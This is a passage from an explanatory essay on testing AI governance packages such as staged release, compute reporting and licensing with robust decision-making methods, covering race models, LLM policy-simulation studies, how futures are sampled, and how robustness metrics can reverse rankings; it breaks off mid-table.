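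Monitoring is a strong deterrent in a long race, because the income from each round counts for more than the distant prize. In a short race, losing one round's income deters almost no one. Monitoring in a long race can make developers more cautious than is good for them collectively, and Han and colleagues find that weaker monitoring would then raise welfare. Adding developers widens the range in which regulation is needed, because a single unsafe developer is enough to win.

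Compute reporting resembles this monitoring, so by itself it would do little in a short race. A licensing office has a bigger threat, because it can take away the prize. It is easy to add one to the model. If the office refuses a share *q* of unsafe models, an unsafe developer keeps its prize with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and safe behaviour spreads when 3*v*(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) is less than 1. With unsafe developers again 50% faster, the office would have to perform as follows:

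| Risk of a setback | What developers do without a licence | Share of unsafe models the office must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Race, and gain from it on average | More than 72% |
| 40% | Race, though all would gain from safety | More than 63% |
| 60% | Race, though all would gain from safety | More than 44% |
| 80% | Behave safely | None |

An office that stops half of all unsafe models would change developers' behaviour in the 60% future but not in the 40% future. Running the same calculation over many values of *v*, *p* and *q* would fill a column of the table. The calculation also shows that an office that refused safe models as often as unsafe ones would not change developers' behaviour, because both kinds of developer would lose the same share of their earnings. The government's treatment of Fable 5 in June makes this a realistic worry.

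*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies the mathematics of these models to countries and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. But the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes most models for still assuming a winner-takes-all race and leaving out the social setting. A model in which only the winner earns anything cannot show what developers would achieve by testing safety together or promising to share extraordinary profits.

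The assumptions about behaviour are also shaky. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Their choices depended on what their rival had done, whether they were behind, and how they themselves had begun, so attitudes to risk could not fully explain them. Volunteers in an experiment may behave differently from chief executives. But if real developers behave similarly, two futures with identical risks could turn out differently because one developer fell behind early, and the equations above would not account for this.

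### Asking language models

Language models can handle details that are difficult to put in an equation. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) uses short stories instead of equations. It has three stories of about 340 words for each of three harms: political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism. The stories are set in the United States about five years in the future. Members of the public had already suggested remedies, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI.

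A language model rewrites each story as though a chosen set of remedies were in force. A model then rates the old and new versions on five-point scales for how severe the harm is and how many people it affects, and the fall in the ratings counts as the benefit. The full score is

*α* × harm reduction − *β* × cost + *γ* × public support,

where the Greek letters are weights that the user chooses. The four researchers rated the costs themselves.

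There were 31 remedies for political manipulation alone, which allow more than 2 billion combinations. Barnett and colleagues searched these combinations with a genetic algorithm. It starts with random combinations, scores them, and makes new ones by swapping parts between the better scorers. Each remedy then has a 3% chance of being added if absent or removed if present. After many generations, this usually produces good combinations, though not necessarily the best one.

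The weights strongly affected how many remedies the search recommended. When only harm reduction counted, it recommended 11 on average, and the severity rating fell by 1.76 points. When all three parts of the score counted equally, it usually recommended a single remedy, and severity still fell by 1.28 points. One good remedy may achieve most of the possible reduction, or the language model may write a less severe story whenever it is told that a policy is in force. The ratings alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but rewriting the stories with a deliberately useless policy might be.

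Unlike CFG's scoring, this method evaluates the measures in combination, which is an advantage. Experts are still necessary, though, because when cost had no weight, two-thirds of the runs recommended at least one remedy that the researchers considered legally or technically impossible.

But Barnett and colleagues say they measure *perceived* harm. The model's severity ratings followed average human ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79. However, the human raters agreed very little with one another in the first set of ratings (0.07 on a measure of agreement), so the average hides a lot of disagreement. The study also covered only nine stories, far fewer than a thousand futures. One run, for one harm and one set of weights, cost $60 to $180 and took a couple of days.

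*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested language models against records of past policies. Its dataset, PolicyCast, contains 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. Using only evidence from before each decision, the models had to predict whether the policy would pass, whom it would affect, and whether it would benefit or harm them.

A small model trained on earlier cases did best at telling whether a policy would benefit or harm broad groups such as "model developers". It scored 0.85 out of 1, at least 0.17 above much larger models without that training. It scored only 0.62 at identifying which groups a policy would affect. For predicting whether bills would pass, a model given only the text achieved 80% accuracy, averaged over bills that passed and bills that failed. A rule based only on whether the bill was before the US Congress achieved 86%.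 Adding earlier events to the model's input raised its accuracy to 89%.

These predictions could help an analyst check the direction of an effect, or how often a legislature might reject a package, but they do not give the size of an effect. A correct prediction that licensing harms small developers would not show whether it delays their models by 20 days or by 200. Some of the reference answers also come from experts' published opinions, so a high score partly means the model can predict what experts would write.

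Le and colleagues' results give reason to doubt simulations of licensing in which one AI agent plays the regulator and others play the developers. A single prompt covering every affected group beat separate agents for each group, and letting the agents talk to one another brought no consistent improvement. The agents were also highly suggestible. They took a particular action in 6% of cases without prompting, 36% after another agent argued for it, and 41% when the prompt merely listed it as an option. An analyst who mentions evasion in the instructions will probably get more evasion.

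*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares language models playing the race game with 340 of the people in the experiment on falling behind. In the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An analyst who used Gemini to stand in for the developers would find a much greater need for licensing than one who used GPT-5-nano under the same rules.

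Matching the human average would not solve this. The players' histories fell into eleven common patterns. Human players appeared in all eleven, but every race that Claude Opus 5 played fell into just two. The variety among human players matters a lot for a test of robustness, because a package may fail only against an unusual developer.

The equations have the same fault. In an evolutionary model of this game, the share of unsafe choices drops from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk of a setback rises from 60% to 90%. The human players showed no clear difference between those two conditions. An analyst who relied on the model would see packages switch abruptly from failure to success at a point where real people's behavior might hardly change.

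Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model playing the game could follow it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Newer and larger models would very likely do better, but the check is worth repeating for any of them because a model that tracks the race incorrectly can still give answers that look sensible.

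### The study that nobody has done

Since 2022, several advocates have proposed applying RDM to AI governance, as its creators did to water and climate policy. They usually plan to run the RDM loop on an agent-based model, a simulation in which AI developers, regulators and users follow their own rules and react to one another. They would test the packages in tens of thousands of futures. A recent version would offer think tanks free software, or consultants who adapt it to their needs.

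These proposals list possible agents, measures and uncertainties, but they don't give equations, which are the hard part. Mengesha cites a 2025 study that applied RDM to British state support for nuclear power. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an equivalent study for AI that states its equations and tests several governance packages in hundreds of futures or more.

A small first attempt could take the race equations, add the rule that a hold protects the public only until a rival catches up, and count the delay each package causes against it. Experts would set the parameter ranges and criticise the equations. Nobody knows whether developers behave more like the imitators in Han and colleagues' model or like the people in the experiment, so the analyst should run every package under both assumptions and treat the choice between them as another uncertain parameter.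 If licensing wins under one assumption and loses under the other, the parties learn that their disagreement may be about how developers behave.

### When the package changes the future

All of these methods can give wrong estimates if they assume that the choice of package doesn't affect the future. CFG acknowledges that today's policies shape which futures become possible, but its staff scored every option against the same five scenarios.

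The scenarios make this harder to avoid. CFG built them from nine yes-or-no parameters, which give 512 combinations. Its staff then narrowed these down by judgement, with comments from outside experts and from other scenario writers such as the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. One of the nine parameters is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, bind themselves to restrict the most powerful models. Such an agreement is itself a policy, and other policies can make it more or less likely. Tools for verifying it look useful in the Diplomacy scenario, where governments are already negotiating one, and less useful in Arms Race. But reliable verification might persuade rivals to start negotiating, and scoring the tools within fixed scenarios leaves out that benefit.

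The error can reverse a ranking. Suppose 200 of 1,000 futures contain an arms race. Licensing passes in 90% of the ordinary futures and 20% of the arms-race futures, while compute reporting passes in 70% of both. Licensing ranks first, passing in 76% of all futures against 70% for compute reporting. Now suppose licensing slows American developers, the US government panics, and an arms race starts in 200 of the ordinary futures. Licensing then passes in only 62% of all futures, and compute reporting ranks first, still at 70%.

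The analyst can fix this by replacing the arms race input with a parameter for how strongly governments react when their own developers slow down. The equations then determine whether a race begins, so the same future can have an arms race under licensing but not under compute reporting. The comparison is still fair because governments have the same tendency to react under both packages. Parameters that the packages largely don't affect, such as how much computation a dangerous model requires, can remain inputs.

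### When developers adapt

Developers will also look for ways around a rule. Suppose ten of them each plan a training run above the European compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and six of those runs are no larger than 1.5 × 10²⁵. An analyst who assumes that nobody reacts will predict ten reports. But if developers are willing to shrink a run by slightly more than a third to avoid reporting it, the government will receive only four. The six smaller models may be nearly as dangerous as before, and the government will know less about them.

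It is unclear whether any developer has deliberately trained a model just under a compute threshold, so the largest cut in training compute that developers would accept to stay under one belongs among the uncertain parameters, perhaps with a range from zero to one half. Including it can change which measures seem worthwhile. For example, the European Commission's power to reclassify models below the threshold may look almost redundant if developers never adapt, but the package may fail without it if they do.

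Developers could find different ways around the other packages. Under staged release, a developer could call a million customers "trusted partners". Under licensing, it could present a new model as a minor update to an approved one, or keep the model for its own use and sell only what it produces. The developers that Han and colleagues model do respond to monitoring, but they can only be safe, be unsafe or copy their rival. They cannot move to another country or split a training run in two.

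A simulation can include only the evasions that somebody thought of. Even if experts' and language models' scores are unreliable, an analyst can ask both how they would get around each rule, then add the plausible answers to the equations. How often an answer comes up should carry little weight, because Le and colleagues' agents readily took up whatever option the prompt mentioned.

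## Choosing which futures to test

Once analysts have equations, they can estimate how a package performs in any future, but they still have to choose which futures to test. Ten values for each of the six disputed parameters would give a million combinations, and a seventh parameter would make it ten million, so analysts test a sample. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) reports that computer-drawn samples in water planning usually contain about 100 to 15,000 futures. How analysts draw the sample can change a pass fraction by tens of percentage points, even if the packages and equations stay the same.

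### Latin hypercube sampling

A popular method is Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a limited number of futures evenly over the range of every parameter. The rule, as Bonham (2023) explains in *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, is to divide each parameter into as many equally likely slices as there are futures and to use every slice once. Here is how it works for four futures and two parameters:

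1. **Set the ranges.** The lag of rivals runs from 0 to 18 months, and compliance from 50% to 100%.
2. **Cut each range into four equal slices.** The first slice of the lag is 0 to 4.5 months, and the first slice of compliance is 50% to 62.5%.
3. **Draw one random value from each slice.** This might give lags of 3, 6, 11 and 16 months, and compliance of 58%, 70%, 79% and 95%.
4. **Shuffle one list and pair it with the other.** The four futures might be 3 months with 79%, 6 months with 58%, 11 months with 95%, and 16 months with 70%.

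With 1,000 futures, each parameter has 1,000 slices. The method is more efficient than drawing every value at random, because four random draws would leave at least one quarter of the lag range empty about 91% of the time.

But it guarantees even coverage only of each parameter separately. Two parameters with four slices each make 16 combinations, and four futures test only four of them. The sample above never combines the shortest lags with the lowest compliance, which may be the worst case for licensing.

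Another common choice is a Sobol sequence, which places each new point in the gaps between earlier ones, so an analyst can add points later without starting again. It has the same difficulty with rare combinations when there are many parameters.

### Parameters that move together

Shuffling the lists treats the parameters as independent, which is often wrong. Better algorithms and distillation reduce the computation needed to train a dangerous model, and they also help rivals catch up. Futures in which dangerous models take little computation to train should therefore tend to have short lags.

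A Gaussian copula is one way to link parameters. It makes high values of one parameter tend to appear with high (or low) values of another, without changing their ranges. For two parameters, the computer draws a pair of correlated numbers from two bell curves, converts each to its percentile, and takes the value at that percentile of the corresponding parameter's range. Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022), in *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*, used a copula to link floods on the Po, in northern Italy, with floods on two of its tributaries.

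Correlation between parameters can change a package's pass fraction by several percentage points. If two parameters are independent, both fall in the worst fifth of their ranges in 4% of futures. If the bell curves have a correlation of 0.6, the share rises to about 10%. The pass fraction of a licensing package that failed in exactly those futures would drop from 96% to about 90%.

Ciullo and colleagues estimated their correlations from 29 years of simulated river flows. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, so an analyst has to guess the correlations and should try several guesses.

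### Ranges and scales

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes somewhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ operations, and nobody knows more than that. A government requires developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, so the rule fails in every future where a dangerous model can be trained with fewer. In what share of futures does the rule fail?

If the analyst spreads the futures evenly on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase gets the same number of futures. Two of the four tenfold steps lie below 10²⁶, so the rule fails in 50% of futures and passes in the rest. If the analyst spreads them evenly on a linear scale, the share of futures in which the rule fails is (10²⁶ − 10²⁴) / (10²⁸ − 10²⁴), or about 1%, so it passes in about 99%.

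Changing the range also matters. The table adds a stricter rule, set at the European compute threshold of 10²⁵, and a range that ends at 10²⁷.

| How the analyst spreads the futures | Futures missed by a rule at 10²⁵ | Futures missed by a rule at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ | 25% | 50% |
| Logarithmic, 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ | 33% | 67% |
| Linear, 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ | 0.1% | 1% |
| Linear, 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ | 0.9% | 10% |

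On a linear scale up to 10²⁸, it hardly seems to matter which of the two rules a government adopts, but the stricter rule halves the failures on a logarithmic scale. The choice of scale can also reverse a ranking of packages. If staged release passes in 70% of futures however much computation a dangerous model needs, it beats the 10²⁶ reporting rule on the logarithmic scale and loses to it on the linear one.

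The logarithmic scale is more sensible here. The linear scale puts 90% of the futures above 10²⁷ operations, which amounts to near-certainty that only enormous training runs are dangerous. Hardly any analyst who spread the futures evenly would intend that. But the logarithmic scale is an assumption too, and for other parameters the choice is less obvious. Suppose AI capabilities double every 3 to 12 months. An analyst could sample the speed of progress uniformly in two ways. Spreading the doubling times evenly gives a third of the futures a doubling time under six months. Spreading the number of doublings per year evenly, from one to four, raises that share to two-thirds.

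Testing a narrow range of futures tends to favour fixed rules. McPhail and colleagues describe a 2012 study of airport planning by Kwakkel and others, in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when the futures covered a narrow range of passenger demand. The adaptive plan did better when the range was wider. An analyst who tests AI packages only in futures close to present forecasts could likewise find little value in a power to revise the rules. But a very wide range may fill the ensemble with futures that none of the parties takes seriously.

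### Combinations that a sample misses

Suppose licensing leads to disaster only when AI progresses fast, dangerous models are cheap to train, rivals are close behind, and few developers comply. Each of these four parameters has to be in the worst fifth of its range. If the four are independent, disaster occurs in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%, of the space of possible futures.

An ensemble of 1,000 random futures will contain 1.6 such futures on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.9984^1,000, or about 20%, so about one analyst in five would report no disasters. An analyst would need about 1,900 futures for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the disaster depended on the worst fifth of all six parameters, 1,000 futures would miss it about 94% of the time.

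Latin hypercube sampling barely helps to capture futures in which several parameters are bad at once. It guarantees that exactly 200 of the 1,000 futures fall in the worst fifth of each parameter's distribution, but they may be a different 200 for each parameter.

Finding one or two disasters isn't much better than finding none, because two cases are too few for an analyst to learn which conditions disasters have in common. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) also criticizes sparse sampling because it can leave the scenarios analysts identify with little statistical support.

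The figure of 0.16% also depends on the four parameters being independent. If they moved together perfectly, the region would fill 20% of the space. A realistic correlation would put the share somewhere between the two, so an analyst who assumes independence could mistake a fairly ordinary danger for a very rare one.

### How many futures are enough

Larger samples reduce random error, which is usually small for the pass fraction. With 1,000 random futures and a true pass fraction of 94%, the estimate will normally be within 1.5 percentage points of the true value. Bonham tested how small an ensemble of futures can be before the ranking gets worse, using 463 policies for sharing water from Lake Mead, on the Colorado River. A smaller ensemble would have been useful because an earlier analysis of the river basin had taken two months of continuous computing.

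Bonham ranked the policies across 500 futures, then ranked them again using smaller samples of 50 to 450 drawn from the same 500, with 30 samples of each size. A sample counted as accurate if its ranking had a correlation of at least 0.975 with the ranking from all 500. On the measure Bonham used, this means that about 99% of pairs of policies stay in the same order, leaving ties aside.

Rankings by pass fraction needed 50 to 300 futures, depending on the goal, and rankings by regret needed more. Bonham scored each policy by the regret it exceeded in only a tenth of futures, and ranking by that score took at least 400 futures for two of the goals. For the third, the largest shortage in any year, even samples of 450 were usually not accurate enough. A likely reason is that this score depends on a policy's worst results, and a small sample has few of them.

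The study also found that the distances between the futures in a sample predicted well how accurate the sample's ranking would be. An analyst can calculate these distances without running the model, so checking a sample this way takes little compute.

This is encouraging for analysts with slow models, but it does not show that 500 futures were enough. Bonham took the ranking from all 500 as correct, so a disaster missing from that ensemble would also be missing from every smaller sample. Adding futures also doesn't correct a poor choice of scale. In the compute example, a million futures would still give a failure rate of 50% or 1%, depending on the scale.

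### What happens when researchers change the sample

Several studies have deliberately varied how they sample futures, and their results differ. Quinn and colleagues (2020) examined how drought would affect hundreds of water-rights holders in the upper Colorado basin. They built four ensembles, based on historical records, reconstructions of the more distant past, climate projections, and all three combined. According to Ciullo and colleagues, the choice of ensemble dramatically changed both the robustness scores and which parameters seemed critical. Eos, an earth science magazine, reported that it also changed how shortages were distributed among users and which factors planners would want to monitor.

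Reis and Shortridge (2020) repeated a Robust Decision Making analysis with four distributions of the uncertain parameters. The choice of distribution changed which parameters they identified as dangerous, and over what ranges.

McPhail and colleagues found, more reassuringly, that most rankings hardly changed when they tested plans in different sets of futures. They used a standard hypothetical problem in which a town pollutes a lake, with five uncertain parameters and 4,611 plans for limiting the pollution. They tested the plans in 300 sets of 20 to 100 futures. In some sets the futures were spread evenly, in some they were clustered around four contrasting futures, and in others they ran in a line from the best conditions to the worst. The robustness scores often differed by more than 10% from one kind of set to another, and the distribution of the futures mattered more than their number.

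AI packages may not behave like the plans for the lake. Those plans all limit the same pollution, so a future with a fragile lake is probably bad for nearly all of them. AI packages fail for different reasons. Adding futures in which dangerous models are cheap to train lowers the score of compute reporting but may not affect staged release, so it can easily change the ranking. Scores in the lake study were also more sensitive where results jumped at a tipping point, and a reporting rule has such a jump at its compute threshold.

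Ciullo and colleagues' study of the Po River is a closer comparison because its options work in different ways. A government could raise the levees, strengthen them, or do nothing. The main uncertainty was how high the water could rise before a levee broke. In the standard analysis, every level from the top of the levee to two metres below it was equally likely. The researchers then recalculated the ranking under 15 bell-shaped distributions, with averages from 0.6 to 1.3 metres below the top.

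They ranked the options in five flood-prone areas by how often each kept damage below a threshold:

- In one area, strengthening the levees always came first.
- In another, raising them always came first.
- In a third, strengthening came first under even sampling, with 81% against 75% for both alternatives, but it never came first under any of the 15 other distributions.
- In the last two, first place switched between raising the levees and doing nothing, depending on how weak the levees were.

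All 15 distributions made very strong and very weak levees rarer than uniform sampling did, which may explain the result in the third area. An option can rank first because of how it performs in futures at the edges of the ranges, which the parties may have the least reason to think likely.

Sampling can also affect which options people propose. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* describes a computer search for good ways to manage reservoirs in Tanzania's Rufiji basin. When the researchers gave the search different sets of climate scenarios, it found designs that differed in important ways. If officials draft an AI package to do well in one set of futures, testing it in the same set will overstate how well it works.

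Reed (2020), in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*, concludes from Quinn and colleagues' work that no way of exploring such problems is strictly neutral, and that analysts should vary the sampling as they vary everything else. This seems right. The lake study shows that a ranking may stay the same when the sampling changes, but analysts can only find out by testing it.

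### Repeating the ranking under several distributions

The easiest precaution is to publish the range, scale and distribution of every parameter, along with any correlations, which takes about a line per parameter. This does not correct a bad choice, but it lets readers spot one. For example, a reader who sees "10²⁴ to 10²⁸ operations, linear" can object to the range or to the linear scale.

The analyst can then repeat the ranking under other distributions. Rerunning every simulation for each distribution would take 45,000 runs for three packages, 1,000 futures and 15 distributions. That is trivial for the race equations but requires a lot of computation if a language model has to play every developer.

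Ciullo and colleagues avoided the cost by reweighting the runs they already had. Each future *i* gets a weight

*c(i)* = *f(i)* / *h(i)*,

where *h(i)* is how densely the analyst sampled that part of the space, and *f(i)* is how densely the alternative distribution would have sampled it. To get the new pass fraction, the analyst adds up the weights of the futures in which the package passes and divides by the total number of futures.

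For example, a study might test 1,000 futures spread evenly on the logarithmic scale from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ operations. An official thinks there is an 80% chance that dangerous capability needs less than 10²⁶ operations. Half of the sampled futures fall below 10²⁶, so each of them gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and each future above 10²⁶ gets 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The reporting rule passes only in the upper half, so reweighting lowers its pass fraction from 50% to 20% without running any new futures.

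Reweighting existing runs can also show whether the important parameters change when the assumed input distributions change. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) uses this method to check Sobol' indices, which measure how much each input contributes to the variation in a model's results.

Reweighting works badly when the original sample has few futures in a region that the new distribution weights heavily. Suppose the analyst sampled on the linear scale and wants the logarithmic result. Only about ten of the 1,000 futures lie below 10²⁶, and those ten would have to carry half the total weight. By a standard approximation, the ensemble would then be about as informative as eight or nine equally weighted futures. Reweighting from logarithmic to linear is much safer and leaves the equivalent of about 220 equally weighted futures. It is therefore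 better to start with a sample that covers every region somebody might care about. If a party thinks the true value lies outside the sampled range, the analyst has to run new futures.

### Searching for failures

None of this will find a disaster in a region that the sample missed. An analyst can search for one directly, as Robalino and Lempert did when they checked about 5,000 more points for exceptions to their advice on carbon taxes.

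A simple search starts from a future in which licensing passes, changes one parameter slightly, and keeps the change if the loss gets larger. It repeats this until no small change increases the loss, then starts again from another future. The search needs the size of the losses, because a pass-or-fail result gives it no direction until it has found a failure. It can also get stuck if losses stay flat and then jump, so it needs many starting points. McPhail and colleagues cite related methods that look for the conditions in which one option overtakes another. These methods would suit two parties who favour different packages.

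The search requires extra runs and a good deal of human judgement. A computer searching for the largest loss will readily combine parameter values that make no sense together, or exploit an error in the equations, so somebody has to check whether each disaster is plausible. Finding no disasters is weak evidence of safety, since a search from a different starting point might have found one.

The analyst also has to keep futures found by searching for failures out of the pass fraction, because they were selected for the package failing in them. If licensing passes in 940 of 1,000 sampled futures and a search finds 200 more failures, adding them would reduce its pass fraction from 94% to 78% only because the analyst looked harder.

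### Sampling the severe region more densely

Once experts or a search have located a dangerous region, the analyst can sample many futures there and use weights to correct for the oversampling. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and it uses the same formula as before.

The analyst draws 300 of the 1,000 futures from the severe region that fills 0.16% of the space and 700 from everywhere else. Each future inside the region gets a weight of 0.0016 / 0.3, or about 0.005, and each one outside gets 0.9984 / 0.7, or about 1.43. If licensing fails in 180 of the 300 severe futures and 35 of the 700 others, its pass fraction is 78.5% without the weights and 94.9% with them.

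This method makes the estimate for the ordinary futures slightly noisier, because it uses 700 of them instead of 1,000. It also requires the analyst to know which region of futures is dangerous, and that region may differ for each package. An analyst who samples only the region that is bad for licensing will learn much more about how licensing fails than about how the other packages fail.

In return, the analyst has 180 severe failures to study, where an ordinary sample would probably have had one or none. Together they still lower the pass fraction by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

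## Scoring the packages and why the rankings disagree

If the threshold is 10 points, a loss of 11 and a loss of 400 each count as one failure. There are many other ways to score a package, and several take the size of the loss into account. These can reverse the ranking of the packages, even when applied to the same results.

### An example with 1,000 futures

Suppose an analyst has tested three packages in 1,000 futures and sorted the futures into four scenarios. The numbers are fictional. Losses are in points that combine harm and delay, and the parties accept any loss up to 10 points.

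| Scenario | Futures | Staged release | Compute reporting | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 300 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Harm after release | 500 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Training below the compute threshold | 140 | 8 | 60 | 30 |
| Harm before release | 60 | 400 | 200 | 40 |

When progress is slow, AI does little damage, so most of the loss comes from delay, and licensing delays models the longest. When harm comes after release, all three packages prevent most of it. When developers can train dangerous models below the compute threshold, officials get no reports about them. The licensing office misses some of these models too, but it can call others in for review.

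Staged release does not help when harm comes before release. A report at least gives officials some warning. The licence in this example covers training as well as release, so officials can demand precautions before the developer starts training.

A real analysis would give harm and delay separate thresholds. One number per cell keeps the arithmetic short.

### Six measures

Let *L(i, j)* be the loss of package *i* in future *j*, *N* the number of futures and *T* the threshold. Here are six common measures, worked out for staged release:

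- **Pass fraction:** the number of futures in which *L(i, j)* ≤ *T*, divided by *N*. Staged release passes in 300 + 500 + 140 = 940 futures, or 94%.
- **Mean loss:** the sum of *L(i, j)* over all futures, divided by *N*. This is (300 × 4 + 500 × 6 + 140 × 8 + 60 × 400) / 1,000 = 29.3.
- **Maximin:** the largest *L(i, j)* over all futures, which is 400. The name comes from problems in which high scores are good, so that the analyst maximises the minimum. With losses, the analyst looks for the smallest maximum.
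- **Minimax regret:** the largest regret over all futures, where regret is *R(i, j)* = *L(i, j)* − the smallest loss of any package in future *j*. Staged release has its largest regret when harm comes before release: 400 − 40 = 360.
- **90th-percentile loss:** the analyst lists the package's losses from smallest to largest and takes the one in position 0.9 × *N*. The 900th loss is 8.
- **Average loss in the worst tenth:** the sum of the last 0.1 × *N* losses on that list, divided by 0.1 × *N*. The worst 100 futures contain 60 losses of 400 and 40 losses of 8, which average 243.

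High scores are good for the pass fraction and bad for the other five.

| Measure | Staged release | Compute reporting | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass fraction | **94%** | 80% | 50% |
| Mean loss | 29.3 | 25.5 | **14.8** |
| Worst loss (maximin) | 400 | 200 | **40** |
| Largest regret | 360 | 160 | **22** |
| 90th-percentile loss | **8** | 60 | 30 |
| Average loss in the worst tenth | 243 | 144 | **36** |

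Staged release ranks first on two measures and last on the other four. Licensing ranks first on those four, although it has the worst pass fraction. It never does very well, but its losses stay between 8 and 40.

The 90th-percentile loss measures a bad future instead of a typical one, but it ignores the worst 10% of futures and so misses the disasters, which fill only 6%. At the 95th percentile, the score of staged release jumps from 8 to 400, and licensing takes the lead with 40. The average loss over the worst tenth of futures includes the disasters without requiring the analyst to guess how rare they are. It would still dilute a disaster that occurred in only one future in 1,000.

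Maximin has a different weakness, because it ranks packages only by their worst loss. A package that lost 41 points in one future and nothing in the other 999 would rank below licensing, whose worst loss is 40. Few people would choose licensing on that basis unless they were sure the worst future would happen. Adding one extreme future to the sample can also change the score a great deal.

Hurwicz's rule tries to soften maximin by using the best case too. The score is

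*α* × worst loss + (1 − *α*) × best loss,

where the user picks *α*, a weight between 0 and 1. Compute reporting, which leads on none of the six measures, wins under this rule if *α* is below about 4%, because its best loss is only 2. Above that, licensing wins. The rule still ignores everything between the two extremes, so an analyst could change hundreds of ordinary results without affecting the score.

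### Where the rankings part

In *Robustness Metrics* (2018), McPhail, Maier and colleagues break each measure into three steps. The analyst transforms the results, selects which futures to use, and then combines the selected results into one number.

| Measure | Transform | Select | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass fraction | 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure | All futures | Mean |
| Mean loss | None | All futures | Mean |
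| Maximin | None | The package's worst future | None needed |
| Minimax regret | Loss becomes regret | The future with the largest regret | None needed |
| 90th-percentile loss | None | The future at the 90th percentile | None needed |
| Average loss in the worst tenth | None | The worst tenth | Mean |

This helps explain why two rankings differ. The pass fraction and the mean loss both average over all the futures and differ only in the transformation, yet they rank the three packages in exactly opposite orders. The reversal therefore comes from replacing each loss with a 1 or a 0. Losses of 14 and 400 both become 0, so the difference between them no longer affects the score.

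Switching from maximin to the 90th-percentile loss changes only which future the analyst selects, but it moves staged release from last place to first.

Changing losses to regrets does not change the ranking if the analyst averages over all the futures. The mean regrets are 22.2 for staged release, 18.4 for compute reporting and 7.7 for licensing. Each is the package's mean loss minus 7.1, the average loss of the best available package in each future, and subtracting the same number from every score cannot change their order.

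A ranking by regret can change when the analyst looks only at part of the range, such as the largest regrets. *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, a set of university lecture notes, gives an example with three actions and three scenarios. The regrets are 0, 2 and 14 for the first action; 6, 0 and 7 for the second; and 11, 1 and 0 for the third. The third action has the lowest average regret (4.0, against 5.3 for the first and 4.3 for the second). But the second has the smallest maximum regret (7, against 14 for the first and 11 for the third), so it ranks first under minimax regret.

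A package's largest regret also depends on which other packages are in the comparison. If Congress ruled out licensing and the analyst deleted its column, the largest regret would fall from 360 to 200 for staged release and from 160 to 52 for compute reporting, even though neither package had changed. The order stays the same here, but in other tables deleting a losing option can change the winner.

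Anyone who wants to program these measures can start with *Guidance framework and software for understanding and achieving system robustness* (2021), by McPhail, Maier and colleagues, which gives formulas for each step. However, the printed formula for regret contains an error. It should compare an option's result with the best result of any option in the same future, but it uses that same option's best result in any future instead. As printed, it would give licensing a regret of 40 − 8 = 32 when harm comes before release, even though no other package does better there.

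### Why reweighting doesn't help

An official might think harm before release is much more likely than 60 futures in 1,000, and reweight the futures to match. Reweighting changes the mean losses, but it can never put licensing ahead on pass fraction.

Let *w₁*, *w₂*, *w₃* and *w₄* be the weights of the four scenarios, in the order of the first table, adding up to 1. The pass fractions are then

- *w₁* + *w₂* + *w₃* for staged release,
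- *w₁* + *w₂* for compute reporting, and
- *w₂* for licensing.

Weights cannot be negative, so staged release always scores at least as well as compute reporting, which always scores at least as well as licensing. Licensing passes only in futures where harm comes after release, and the other two packages also pass in those futures.

In the extreme case, if everybody were certain that harm would come before release, all three packages would have a pass fraction of 0%, and the score would give no reason to prefer a loss of 40 to a loss of 400.

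This limits what an analyst can learn from the checks on sampling. The ranking by pass fraction in this example would hold under *every* distribution of the four scenarios, and it would still put the package with the worst disasters first. So a ranking can look solid because it holds under 15 different distributions and still have this flaw.

An older definition, from *Robustness of Water Resources Systems* (Hashimoto, Loucks and Stedinger, 1982), partly avoids the problem. It defines robustness as the likelihood that a project will cost no more than some multiple of the cheapest possible system for the conditions that occur. This is a pass fraction with a threshold that varies between futures. If a package in the example passes when its loss is at most twice the lowest available in that future, staged release passes in 94% of futures, compute reporting in 80% and licensing in 56%. Under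 this rule, only licensing passes when harm comes before release, so giving those futures enough extra weight would rank it first.

That version also has oddities. Licensing fails in the slow futures with a loss of 14, because compute reporting loses only 2 there, but it passes in the worst futures with a loss of 40. A voter who cares about the size of the harm might find that hard to accept. This version also counts a loss five times the best one and a loss ten times the best one as equal failures.

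### Moving the threshold

The parties accepted losses of up to 10, but another group might have chosen 20 or 40. The table shows how the pass fractions change.

| Acceptable loss | Staged release | Compute reporting | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | **30%** | 0% |
| 7 | **80%** | 30% | 0% |
| 10 | **94%** | 80% | 50% |
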